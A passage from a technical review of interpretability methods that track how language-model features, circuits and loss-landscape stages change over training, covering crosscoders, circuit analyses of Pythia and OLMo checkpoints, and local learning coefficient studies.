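In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared fewer checkpoints but measured causal effects for each one. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, choosing checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed markedly. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement was near chance after 128 million training tokens, rose above 90% by 4 billion, and then stayed stable up to 286 billion.

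Their measure starts from

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb).

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature at checkpoint t is the increase in m when the researcher sets the feature's strength to zero. They estimate it from gradients, then divide its absolute value by the sum over the checkpoints:

RelIEᵗ = |IEᵗ| / (|IE¹| + |IE²| + |IE³|).

A value of 1 means that the feature affected the answer at that checkpoint only. Because this is a ratio, it hides the size of the effect, but they applied it only to features with the largest effects. Some of the features in Pythia-1B were:

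| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance shifted from detectors for particular words and endings to detectors for grammatical classes. Many of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered almost exclusively at one checkpoint, either 4 billion or 286 billion tokens, although accuracy was about the same at both. This suggests that the model partly changed which features it used to get the verbs right.

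The order is less regular in OLMo-1B. A detector for nouns formed from verbs had its entire effect at the earliest checkpoint compared, whereas a similar one in Pythia mattered mainly at the end. Three detectors for plural nouns also seemed to follow one another. The first had all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, the second had all of its at 33 billion, and the third had 71% of its effect at 3 trillion. The model may have replaced its plural detector twice, or the crosscoder may have split one changing detector into three entries.

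In BLOOM-1B, features shared across languages replaced features for a single language during training. At 6 billion tokens, for instance, one feature detected main verbs only in English. The number of important features shared across languages was clearly higher at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, though performance on the agreement task was similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues labeled the features themselves, without seeing the RelIE values, and acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective.

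### A dictionary for the output matrix

A feature can gain influence on the answer without changing at all, because the later layers that respond to it also change. The last of these steps is the output matrix, or readout, which has one row w for each token in the vocabulary. If h is the final hidden state, the token's logit is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

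Only the first term comes purely from the hidden state. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". But when He and colleagues decoded the same hidden state with the final checkpoint's readout, "are" scored higher. The point in training when the model's answers begin to show agreement therefore depends partly on the development of the readout. The attribution scores above have the same ambiguity, because the gradient of m passes through each checkpoint's own later layers and readout.

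To follow the readout, He and colleagues trained crosscoders on its rows instead of activations, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and of OLMo-2-7B. Each feature corresponds to a group of tokens whose rows change together. The method needs only the saved weights, not text. In the three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, the same period when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. General categories of words, such as nouns for animals, also became decodable from the rows during this period.

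The joint dictionaries fitted the rows almost as well as SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint's readout, with far fewer active features. They also reconstructed Pythia-160M checkpoints left out of the training almost as well as those included, so at least in that model the features change smoothly enough to interpolate. Despite both results, another random seed might still divide the same development into different features.

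He and colleagues then trained four small models with 31 million parameters each. Raising only the readout's learning rate made the models' answers catch up sooner with what a probe could decode, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but changing the learning rate directly gives stronger evidence than observing that two changes happened at the same point in training.

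### False absences

A feature's decoder norm can also be near zero when the feature is present. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), identifies two ways the L1 penalty causes this.

The first is complete shrinkage. In the worked example, the best decoder length was s − λ/2, or zero if s was below λ/2. Suppose the step-0 network represented endorsements with a signal of length 0.08. With λ = 0.2, the decoder length would still be zero. The crosscoder would leave the signal in its reconstruction error, and the researcher would conclude that the feature emerged later.

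The second is latent decoupling. Suppose the crosscoder reconstructs endorsements with one general feature at the late checkpoint, but with two narrower features, one for science and one for history, at the early checkpoint. Each endorsed prompt activates only one of the narrow features, so using the general feature at the early checkpoint would give the same L1 penalty. The general feature's norm at the early checkpoint can therefore be zero even though the early network represents every endorsement.

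Minder and colleagues test for both problems with a method they call latent scaling. Applied to checkpoints, it takes a feature that seems to exist only late and finds the multiple β of its late contribution that best fits the early activations:

β_early = Σₓ f(x) d·a_early(x) / Σₓ f(x)²‖d‖²,

where d is the late decoder vector. They compute β_late in the same way from the late activations and compare the two. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is truly new, and a ratio near 1 that it was there all along. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's error and on its reconstruction separates the two problems, because shrinkage leaves the signal in the error while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

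In an L1 crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed a test of whether they were really exclusive to it.

Latent scaling needs an adjustment for pretraining. It tests for the late direction in the early activations, which works if fine-tuning has barely moved the coordinates. In the worked example, the endorsement signal lies along the first coordinate at step 1,000 and the second at step 143,000, so β would be zero at step 1,000 and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the feature is new. To avoid this, the researcher would have to rotate the activations into alignment first, or train a probe at each checkpoint as Ge and colleagues did.

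The measure that Bayazit and colleagues use, RelIE, is also subject to these artifacts. Setting a feature's strength to zero changes the reconstructed activation by −fᵢdᵢᵗ. If the L1 penalty has reduced dᵢᵗ to zero, both this change and the indirect effect are zero. They checked RelIE by removing features one at a time, and its average rank correlation with the relative damage at two checkpoints was about 0.95. This supports the gradient estimate, but removing a feature through the same decoder can't reveal that the decoder vector is wrongly zero. Some of the features that seemed to matter at only one checkpoint, including OLMo's plural detectors, could be products of decoupling.

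Ge and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, which levels off for large contributions. Tanh is almost linear for small contributions, so the penalty still pushes weak features toward zero almost as strongly as L1 would. Their probe check would have revealed widespread false absences, at least in the small dictionary.

### BatchTopK and Delta-Crosscoder

For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the nk largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty on length, so weak signals no longer shrink just for being weak. It also discourages decoupling, because an endorsed prompt would then activate the general feature for the late checkpoint and a narrow one for the early checkpoint, using two of the nk places instead of one.

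In Gemma, a BatchTopK crosscoder assigned some features only to the chat model, and nearly all of them passed the latent scaling test. Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 features that leaned most toward the chat model and split them into a stronger-leaning half and a weaker-leaning half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Early in a response, the stronger-leaning half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the weaker-leaning half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features that leaned most toward the chat model did no better than the rest.

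BatchTopK has a weakness of its own. Features that are common to both models and fire often win most of the places, so a rare feature from a small amount of fine-tuning may never enter the dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They reserve 20% of the features as shared and add a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations:

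L_Δ = ‖(a_ft − a_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

In this method, z_Δ contains only the strengths of the non-shared features, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Part of the training text is each model's responses to general prompts, so the effects of fine-tuning appear in it more often. In ten models, each with a deliberately planted behavior, the method found features that control that behavior.

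Those were all pairs of a base model and a lightly fine-tuned version. The delta loss may work badly between distant pretraining checkpoints. If training only rotates a shared feature from d to Rd, the activations still differ by f(Rd − d), and the non-shared features have to account for that difference. A mere change of coordinates would then fill the dictionary with apparently new features unless the researcher aligned the checkpoints beforehand.

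### Rebuilds that pass for one feature

Even a crosscoder free of these artifacts does not reliably detect a rebuild, because it groups representations by which inputs activate them. Minder and colleagues note that the architecture can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

Suppose the copying and person-guessing networks each have a signal that is 1 for a favorable opinion of milk and 0 otherwise. Each signal is on for half of the users, and the two disagree for a share q of users. If a single crosscoder feature must represent both signals, its best value when they disagree is 0.5. It then explains a share 1 − q of the variance at both checkpoints, or 98% at q = 0.02. The two computations would look like one continuous feature, whose decoder might or might not change direction between the checkpoints.

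The crosscoder could instead assign each network its own feature, which would remove the remaining error. Whether it does so depends on the sparsity rule:

- Under the L1 penalty, both solutions cost the same, so a crosscoder with places to spare will split the feature.
- Under BatchTopK, two separate features take up an average of 1 place per user, compared with (1 + q)/2, or 0.51, for a single one. With so few disagreements, the crosscoder will usually merge them.

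The remedy for false absences therefore makes this kind of false continuity more likely.

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder is slightly more flexible, because a feature is active at a checkpoint only if its strength times its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. A feature can therefore be active on fewer inputs at a checkpoint where its norm is small. But its ranking of inputs stays the same at every checkpoint, so it can become more or less selective during training without switching from responding to stated opinions to responding to backgrounds.

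One argument is that a crosscoder won't combine unrelated features, because they fire in different patterns and combining them would cause errors. This is convincing for features that are unrelated, but not for two computations that agree on 98% of the training text.

Ge and colleagues did observe the opposite error, in which a crosscoder splits one feature into several. Three features in Pythia-160M all fired on long passages with repeated text and contributed to induction, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. When they searched crosscoders of different sizes for features with similar directions, they found 3 in the dictionary of 6,144 features and 8 in the one of 98,304. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was active at each checkpoint. The network was the same in every case, so the number of apparent replacements depended on the size of the dictionary. They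 report that such splits are rare and mostly confined to features that fire often, and suggest that the network gradually refines which inputs make these features fire.

| What training did | Inputs that activate the representation | Likely appearance in the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the coordinates | Same | One feature with a turning decoder |
| Rebuilt the computation | Same | One feature, whose decoder may turn |
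| Rebuilt the computation | Slightly different | One feature or several |
| Refined the same computation | Slightly different | One feature or several |

### Tests that separate the cases

When a feature's decoder direction changes between checkpoints, the researcher can compare the change with the rest of the layer by fitting a Procrustes map to all the layer's activations. The map predicts where each early direction should be at the late checkpoint. If the feature's late direction matches the prediction, a general change of coordinates is enough to explain it. If most other features match their predictions and this one doesn't, the feature has changed in a more specific way. Neither result shows how the network computes the feature.

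To find that out, a researcher needs inputs on which the two computations give different results, and should measure each checkpoint's activation along its own decoder direction. For a dairy farmer who says milk is bad, this gives 0 for the early network and 1 for the late one. The crosscoder's feature strength doesn't show this difference, because it is a single value shared by both checkpoints, 0.5 in this example.

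The same readings could help find such inputs. On the farmer's prompt, the crosscoder's estimate is 0.5 too high for the early network and 0.5 too low for the late one. A researcher could search a large text collection for tokens where a feature's errors have opposite signs at the two checkpoints, without first guessing what the new computation might be. Interference from other features would produce some false positives, and the search can succeed only if the collection includes text from users with atypical opinions.

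If the two computations agree on every available text, the patching test from the milk example can produce a case where they disagree. The researcher patches a word and measures how far the activation at the crosscoder's layer moves along the checkpoint's own decoder direction, rather than how much the answer changes. This shows which words drive the feature at each checkpoint. The test also applies to a split. If the same words drive both features in the same way, the network has probably refined one computation. If different words drive them, it has probably replaced one computation with another. The test would still miss a rebuilt computation that uses the same words but combines them differently.

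## Circuits followed component by component

A crosscoder describes the features in one layer but not how earlier layers compute them. Circuit analysis traces the whole computation from the prompt to the answer. A researcher who repeats it at many checkpoints can see which attention heads join or leave the circuit while the model's answers stay the same.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

The researcher treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if the second can read what the first writes to the residual stream. The search for a circuit uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one with a different correct answer. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct next word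 becomes "John".

A researcher can measure one edge's effect exactly by running the clean prompt with that edge's value taken from the corrupted run, then checking how far the preference for "Mary" drops. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges, so testing each one at all 154 checkpoints would take about 12 million runs per prompt. Attribution methods instead estimate every edge's effect at once. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores each edge by multiplying the difference in its value between the two prompts by an averaged gradient of task performance, much as Ge and colleagues scored crosscoder features.

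The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges and tests whether they are enough to reproduce the behavior by sending corrupted values along all the others. Suppose the whole network puts "Mary" 3 logits ahead of "John" and the circuit alone puts it 2.4 ahead. The circuit's faithfulness, the share of the behavior it reproduces, is then 2.4/3, or 80%. Some studies, such as *MechRL* (2026), instead scale the score so that a circuit with no edges gets 0. If the network with no edges puts "Mary" 3 logits behind, as on the corrupted prompt, the same circuit gets (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 90%. Faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that scale them differently.

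In a study over training, each faithfulness score is relative to the checkpoint's own performance, so it means little before the model has learned the task. For example, if the whole network puts "Mary" only 0.05 logits ahead, a circuit that puts it 0.04 ahead counts as 80% faithful.

### Heads that change roles in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) established this approach in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by following circuits over the Pythia models' 300 billion training tokens. They studied four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest EAP-IG circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance. In one task, greater-than, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They scored this task as the total probability of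 the endings 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32.

In the indirect-object task, name-mover heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the answer. In the greater-than task, successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4, written (4,6), became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its role near the end of training, just as (11,0) began to act more like a successor head. Performance on both tasks stayed roughly level.

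Tigges and colleagues compared whole circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 components that share 50 have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. They report the results as curves without stating values. Components kept entering and leaving the circuits throughout training, but each circuit gradually became more like its final version. Larger models had more stable circuits. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name changed substantially even late in training.

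### The evidence for a stable algorithm

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survived this turnover only for the indirect-object task. They describe three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name movers away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the answer, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

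For each step, they calculated

share = Σ|effect of the expected heads| / Σ|effect of all heads|.

The effects were measured by path patching, which changes a head's output only along its route to the next step. The expected heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, none of the shares changed by a large amount, even when individual heads changed roles.

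The components changed here but the claimed computation did not, so the representation stayed the same in one of the three senses and not in another. On this evidence, training replaced components of the circuit rather than rebuilding it. How confident we can be in this conclusion depends on what the shares can detect.

The researchers worked out the algorithm at the end of training and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. At each one, they sorted the heads into types again using the same thresholds, so a new head counts when it takes over a role. But the shares of the effect that pass through the expected heads don't show what the other heads do. If the shares at three steps were 70%, 50% and 50% and could simply be multiplied, only about 18% of the effect would pass through the expected heads at every step. A second mechanism could grow or shrink in the remainder. A wholesale change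 to a differently organized computation would probably have lowered the shares, so the test is reasonable evidence against such a change.

It is weaker evidence against a change within the head types. S-inhibition heads can signal which name to avoid by the name itself ("not John") or by its position ("not the first name"). Training could shift the balance between these signals without changing any share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which a name-mover head kept its role across prompt templates but carried entirely different internal signals. In the flattery example, the copying and person-guessing networks would both pass a test that checks only whether some head carries information from the user's message to the answer.

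A researcher could check the balance by patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from two other prompts:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name in a different position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" repeats a different name in the same position.

If the first patch has the larger effect at an early checkpoint and the second has the larger effect at a late one, the computation has changed even though the head types are the same.

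Evidence from other models also suggests caution about head types. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that even the type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal for this task differs among models with about a billion parameters. The algorithm was not tested for greater-than, where (11,0) seemed to replace (5,9). The successor heads' total score fell late in training while performance held up. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have had a larger effect, but another computation could also have taken over part of what the heads did.

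### Different circuits from one mechanism

A circuit search can return different components even when the network hasn't changed. Makou and colleagues showed this with a copying task in which a Pythia model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a control that sampled words by natural frequency. For each condition, they ran three searches on fresh prompts in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output.

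| Pythia size | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Benefit carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The overlaps are Jaccard similarities. For the last column, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to a core shared by all conditions. These edges improved accuracy on other bands almost as much as on their own, so they weren't specialized for words of a particular frequency. Circuits from repeated searches on one band also worked about equally well on each other's test prompts, even though only 21% to 27% of edges in the 1.4B model appeared in all three searches. This is likely because several routes can carry the same information, and small differences between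 prompts determine which one the search keeps.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference. The main comparisons treat each head as a unit, so they could miss differences between features inside a head. But the searches and transfer tests can detect real changes of mechanism, since they detected a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

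This variation could easily be mistaken for change over training. Makou and colleagues found an edge overlap of 0.385 between searches on a single set of weights. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share 56% of their edges, so a researcher who found it between two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B might conclude that training had replaced the other 44%.

A high overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 because they shared many of the same MLPs. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. A circuit could therefore look stable over training just because it consists of components that most tasks need. Circuits found for the same task with two different attribution methods had an overlap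 of only 0.23, so a study of checkpoints has to use one method throughout.

### Controls for a comparison between checkpoints

The basic control is to repeat the search at one checkpoint with resampled inputs:

1. Draw several independent sets of prompts for the same task, and find a circuit from each set at both checkpoints.
2. Calculate the average overlap between circuits from the same checkpoint and between circuits from different checkpoints.
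3. Count the difference as turnover only if the overlap between checkpoints is clearly lower.
4. Keep only the early circuit's edges in the late network and measure faithfulness there, then do the reverse.

A deterministic search on the same prompts and weights always returns the same circuit, so without resampling the baseline would be 1. Any difference between checkpoints would then seem to result from training, even if a tiny weight change had only switched which of two redundant edges the search chose. Tigges and colleagues report no resampled baseline, so some of the fluctuation in their curves may come from the search. The evidence that individual heads change roles is stronger, since the role scores measure what each head does.

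A change in circuit size can lower the overlap between two circuits even when no edge has been replaced. If one circuit lies entirely inside another and has half as many edges, their overlap is 0.5. Tigges and colleagues saw circuit sizes fluctuate considerably during training, so it helps to also report what share of the smaller circuit lies within the larger one.

The transfer test in the fourth step is informative only if each circuit is faithful at its own checkpoint. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2. A circuit found on indirect-object prompts with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Because the circuit was already unfaithful on its own prompts, its failure to transfer is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

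The test should also keep only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.85 in the 1.4B model. A test that keeps all these connections could miss a change in where a head sends its output. Even a successful transfer under the stricter test shows only that the old components still suffice, because training may have changed what they compute.

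### Head roles in OLMo and a causal test of replacement

The OLMo runs extend far beyond Pythia's 300 billion tokens. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which heads contribute when OLMo-7B completes factual prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". It used 40 checkpoints from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed to many kinds of token remained fairly consistent, while those specific to one answer changed most. For these answer-specific heads, the overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the final model was only 0.2. However, those two are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, and a head counts as changing roles even if its contribution only just crosses a threshold.

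Large changes can also come late. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a prompt, in 45 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 run. The count stayed at about 100 until about 2 trillion training tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. Neither study's counts show what would happen if the heads were removed. Li and Subramani did remove circuits at OLMo-2-1B checkpoints, but they found the results hard to interpret because the model performed near chance on their tasks for most of training.

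*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides a better template for a causal test. Gao and Gao gave models example sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after a pleasant sentence and "bar" after a complaint. In their proposed algorithm, the model stores each sentence's class and label at the label's position. Later heads then find the stored class that matches a new sentence and copy its label. In attention, keys determine which positions a head reads from and values determine what it copies, so under this algorithm the class should affect the keys and the label should affect the values.

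Patching supported both predictions. In Qwen3-4B, exchanging the labels reversed the model's preference, and the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of that effect. The keys carried most of the effect of replacing one example with a sentence of the other class, while replacing it with another sentence of the same class had almost no effect. The same computation appeared in three models, with different heads in each role. Because the predictions concern what information the network stores and how later heads read it, a researcher could test them at successive checkpoints without assuming that particular types of head perform the computation.

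They also found that about twenty heads write the class to the label positions, and that removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. One head could drop out of a circuit like this with little effect, so it makes more sense to follow the group. Gao and Gao used OLMo 2 checkpoints to study how the circuit emerges, which is a different question from whether one head later replaces another.

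A researcher could test whether one of Pythia's two successor heads, (11,0), replaced the other, (5,9), by removing each head alone and then both together, before and after the apparent handover. If it did, removing (5,9) alone should lower greater-than performance only before the handover, and removing (11,0) alone should lower it only afterward. If removing (5,9) alone makes little difference before the handover but removing both lowers performance, then (11,0) was already available as a backup, and the network had less to rebuild than the role scores suggest.

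## Loss-landscape measurements that locate stage boundaries

A researcher testing whether one head replaced another has to know roughly when the change happened. Repeating a circuit analysis at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute and covers only the chosen task. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the training data constrain a network's weights, can be computed without a task or labels. Researchers look for points in training where the LLC changes.

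### A count of constrained parameters

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula also includes a power of log(1/ε).) With one parameter, the volume is just a length:

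| Loss | Weights within ε of the minimum | Length | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 100w² | −0.1ε^(1/2) to 0.1ε^(1/2) | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused parameter) | all | constant | 0 |

If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range of w that keeps the loss below ε shrinks by a factor of 100 for w², but only by a factor of 10 for w⁴. The loss 100w² is much steeper than w², but both have the same local learning coefficient (LLC) because steepness changes the constant factor c, not the exponent.

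When parameters affect the loss independently, their contributions add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Redundant parameters lower the total. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but an LLC of 1/2, because an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v. The LLC therefore works like a count of the parameters constrained by the data, in which loosely constrained ones count for less.

One advantage of the LLC over a frozen probe is that a pure coordinate change should not change it. If training rotates a layer's activations and the surrounding weights change to match, the loss around the new weights is a rotated copy of the loss around the old ones, so the LLC stays the same. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses a similar symmetry to calculate exact LLCs for specially constructed weights, which researchers can use to check their estimates. However, two different computations can also have the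 same LLC, so an unchanged value doesn't establish that the computation stayed the same.

### Estimating the LLC with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The usual estimator instead samples weights near the checkpoint and computes

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is a number of examples and β an inverse temperature. Only their product matters, and it sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The sampler starts at the checkpoint w* and repeats the step

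w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise has variance η. The gradient ∇ℓ, computed on a small batch of data, pulls the weights toward lower loss. The term with γ pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore. This procedure is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.

For the loss w² with no pull toward the checkpoint, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct LLC. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

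The pull toward the checkpoint makes the estimate less exact. For a loss of aw², the estimator gives

nβa/(2nβa + γ).

With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a parameter with loss 100w² contributes 0.49 to the estimated LLC and one with loss w² contributes 0.14, although the true LLC is 1/2 for both. The estimate therefore depends partly on steepness, so its curve can change over training because the loss becomes steeper or flatter in some parameters, even if the true LLC stays the same.

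### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of two small networks. One was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained pairs (x, y) with y = t·x plus noise, where t was a hidden vector that changed from prompt to prompt. The network had to predict y for a new x.

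They smoothed each LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly leveled off. Then they looked for changes in behavior and structure that coincided with the stages.

| Network | Training steps | Change matched to the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
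| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in the context |
| Language | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples (about zero) |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalization weights fall to zero |
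| Regression | After 320,000 | None found |

Some stage boundaries match changes in the model only loosely, so they give an approximate date for the language model's induction circuit. The heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to read from and write to a shared subspace in the second stage, before their attention patterns changed much. Attention to previous tokens also kept rising through the fourth stage.

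The regression network's third and fourth stages are the most relevant to silent change. During these stages, its performance on typical prompts stayed roughly stable or improved, while its local learning coefficient (LLC) fell sharply. A developer who tested only typical prompts would have missed that the network was becoming less reliable on large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the final normalization step had dropped to zero, so the network's prediction depended on only a handful of dimensions. They think the LLC fell partly because the outputs no longer depended on many of the network's parameters.

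It is unclear whether this counts as a rebuild. The network may have replaced its regression algorithm with one that works only for inputs of ordinary size, or it may have kept the algorithm and discarded capacity that only large inputs needed. The LLC would fall either way. In the language model, the LLC also fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues do not determine why.

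The stages are fairly reproducible. In five runs with different random seeds, the regression network went through the same five stages each time. The language model went through the same first four stages each time, but in three of the runs its last stage split into further stages.

The LLC also revealed more stage boundaries than simpler measurements did. In the regression network, two of the four boundaries were clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which measure the loss's curvature, revealed only one. These measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, whereas the LLC also depends on how many directions are flat or nearly flat.

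### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a clearer change of solution. They used the same kind of regression prompt, but drew the hidden vector t from a fixed list of M vectors. A network can solve this task in two ways:

- Ridge regression works for any t. It estimates t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X and Y hold the examples seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
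- The specialized solution memorizes the list. It averages the M vectors, giving each a weight of exp(−E/2σ²), where E is that vector's total squared error on the examples.

The two differ most near the start of a prompt. In these experiments t had eight coordinates, so ridge regression estimates it very poorly from a single example. If the list has only 16 entries, the same example may rule out most of them.

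Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists containing different numbers of vectors. The fully trained networks behaved like the specialized solution with up to 128 vectors and like ridge regression with 362 or more. For lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the error on new vectors fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialized. Over 150,000 training steps, this error was lowest at step 2,570 for 16 vectors and at step 14,700 for 128. In other small transformers, memorized answers similarly replace in-context learning.

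Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the solution favored after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is its loss and λ its LLC. Suppose the specialized solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and an LLC 20 higher. It wins once 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, which happens at about 20,000 examples. Before that, the simpler solution wins despite its higher loss. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000 examples. A longer list makes ridge regression nearly as accurate as the specialized solution, so it should delay the switch, as it did in the experiments.

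The LLC estimates support part of this account. Among the fully trained networks that had specialized, the LLC rose with the length of the list. It exceeded the LLC for ridge regression at about the list length where the temporary ridge phase began to appear. The LLC stopped rising above 32 vectors, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may mean that those networks had not fully learned the specialized solution.

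The LLC tracked the switch within a training run less reliably. For some of the shorter lists in the middle range, it spiked at about the step where the network turned away from ridge regression. For longer lists, the spike was weaker or absent. In those runs, the switch happened close to a fall in the LLC that affected all the runs, which may have hidden the spike. The fall probably came from the same collapse of weights that Hoogland and colleagues had seen. A researcher with only these LLC curves would have missed some of the changes of solution.

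The Bayesian account predicts that every network will eventually specialize, but those with 362 or more vectors never did. The account also applies to ideal Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may follow different rules. Carroll and colleagues identified the solutions from the networks' predictions and did not trace the internal computation, so the evidence that behavior switched is stronger than the evidence that one mechanism replaced another.

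### Distortions in an LLC curve

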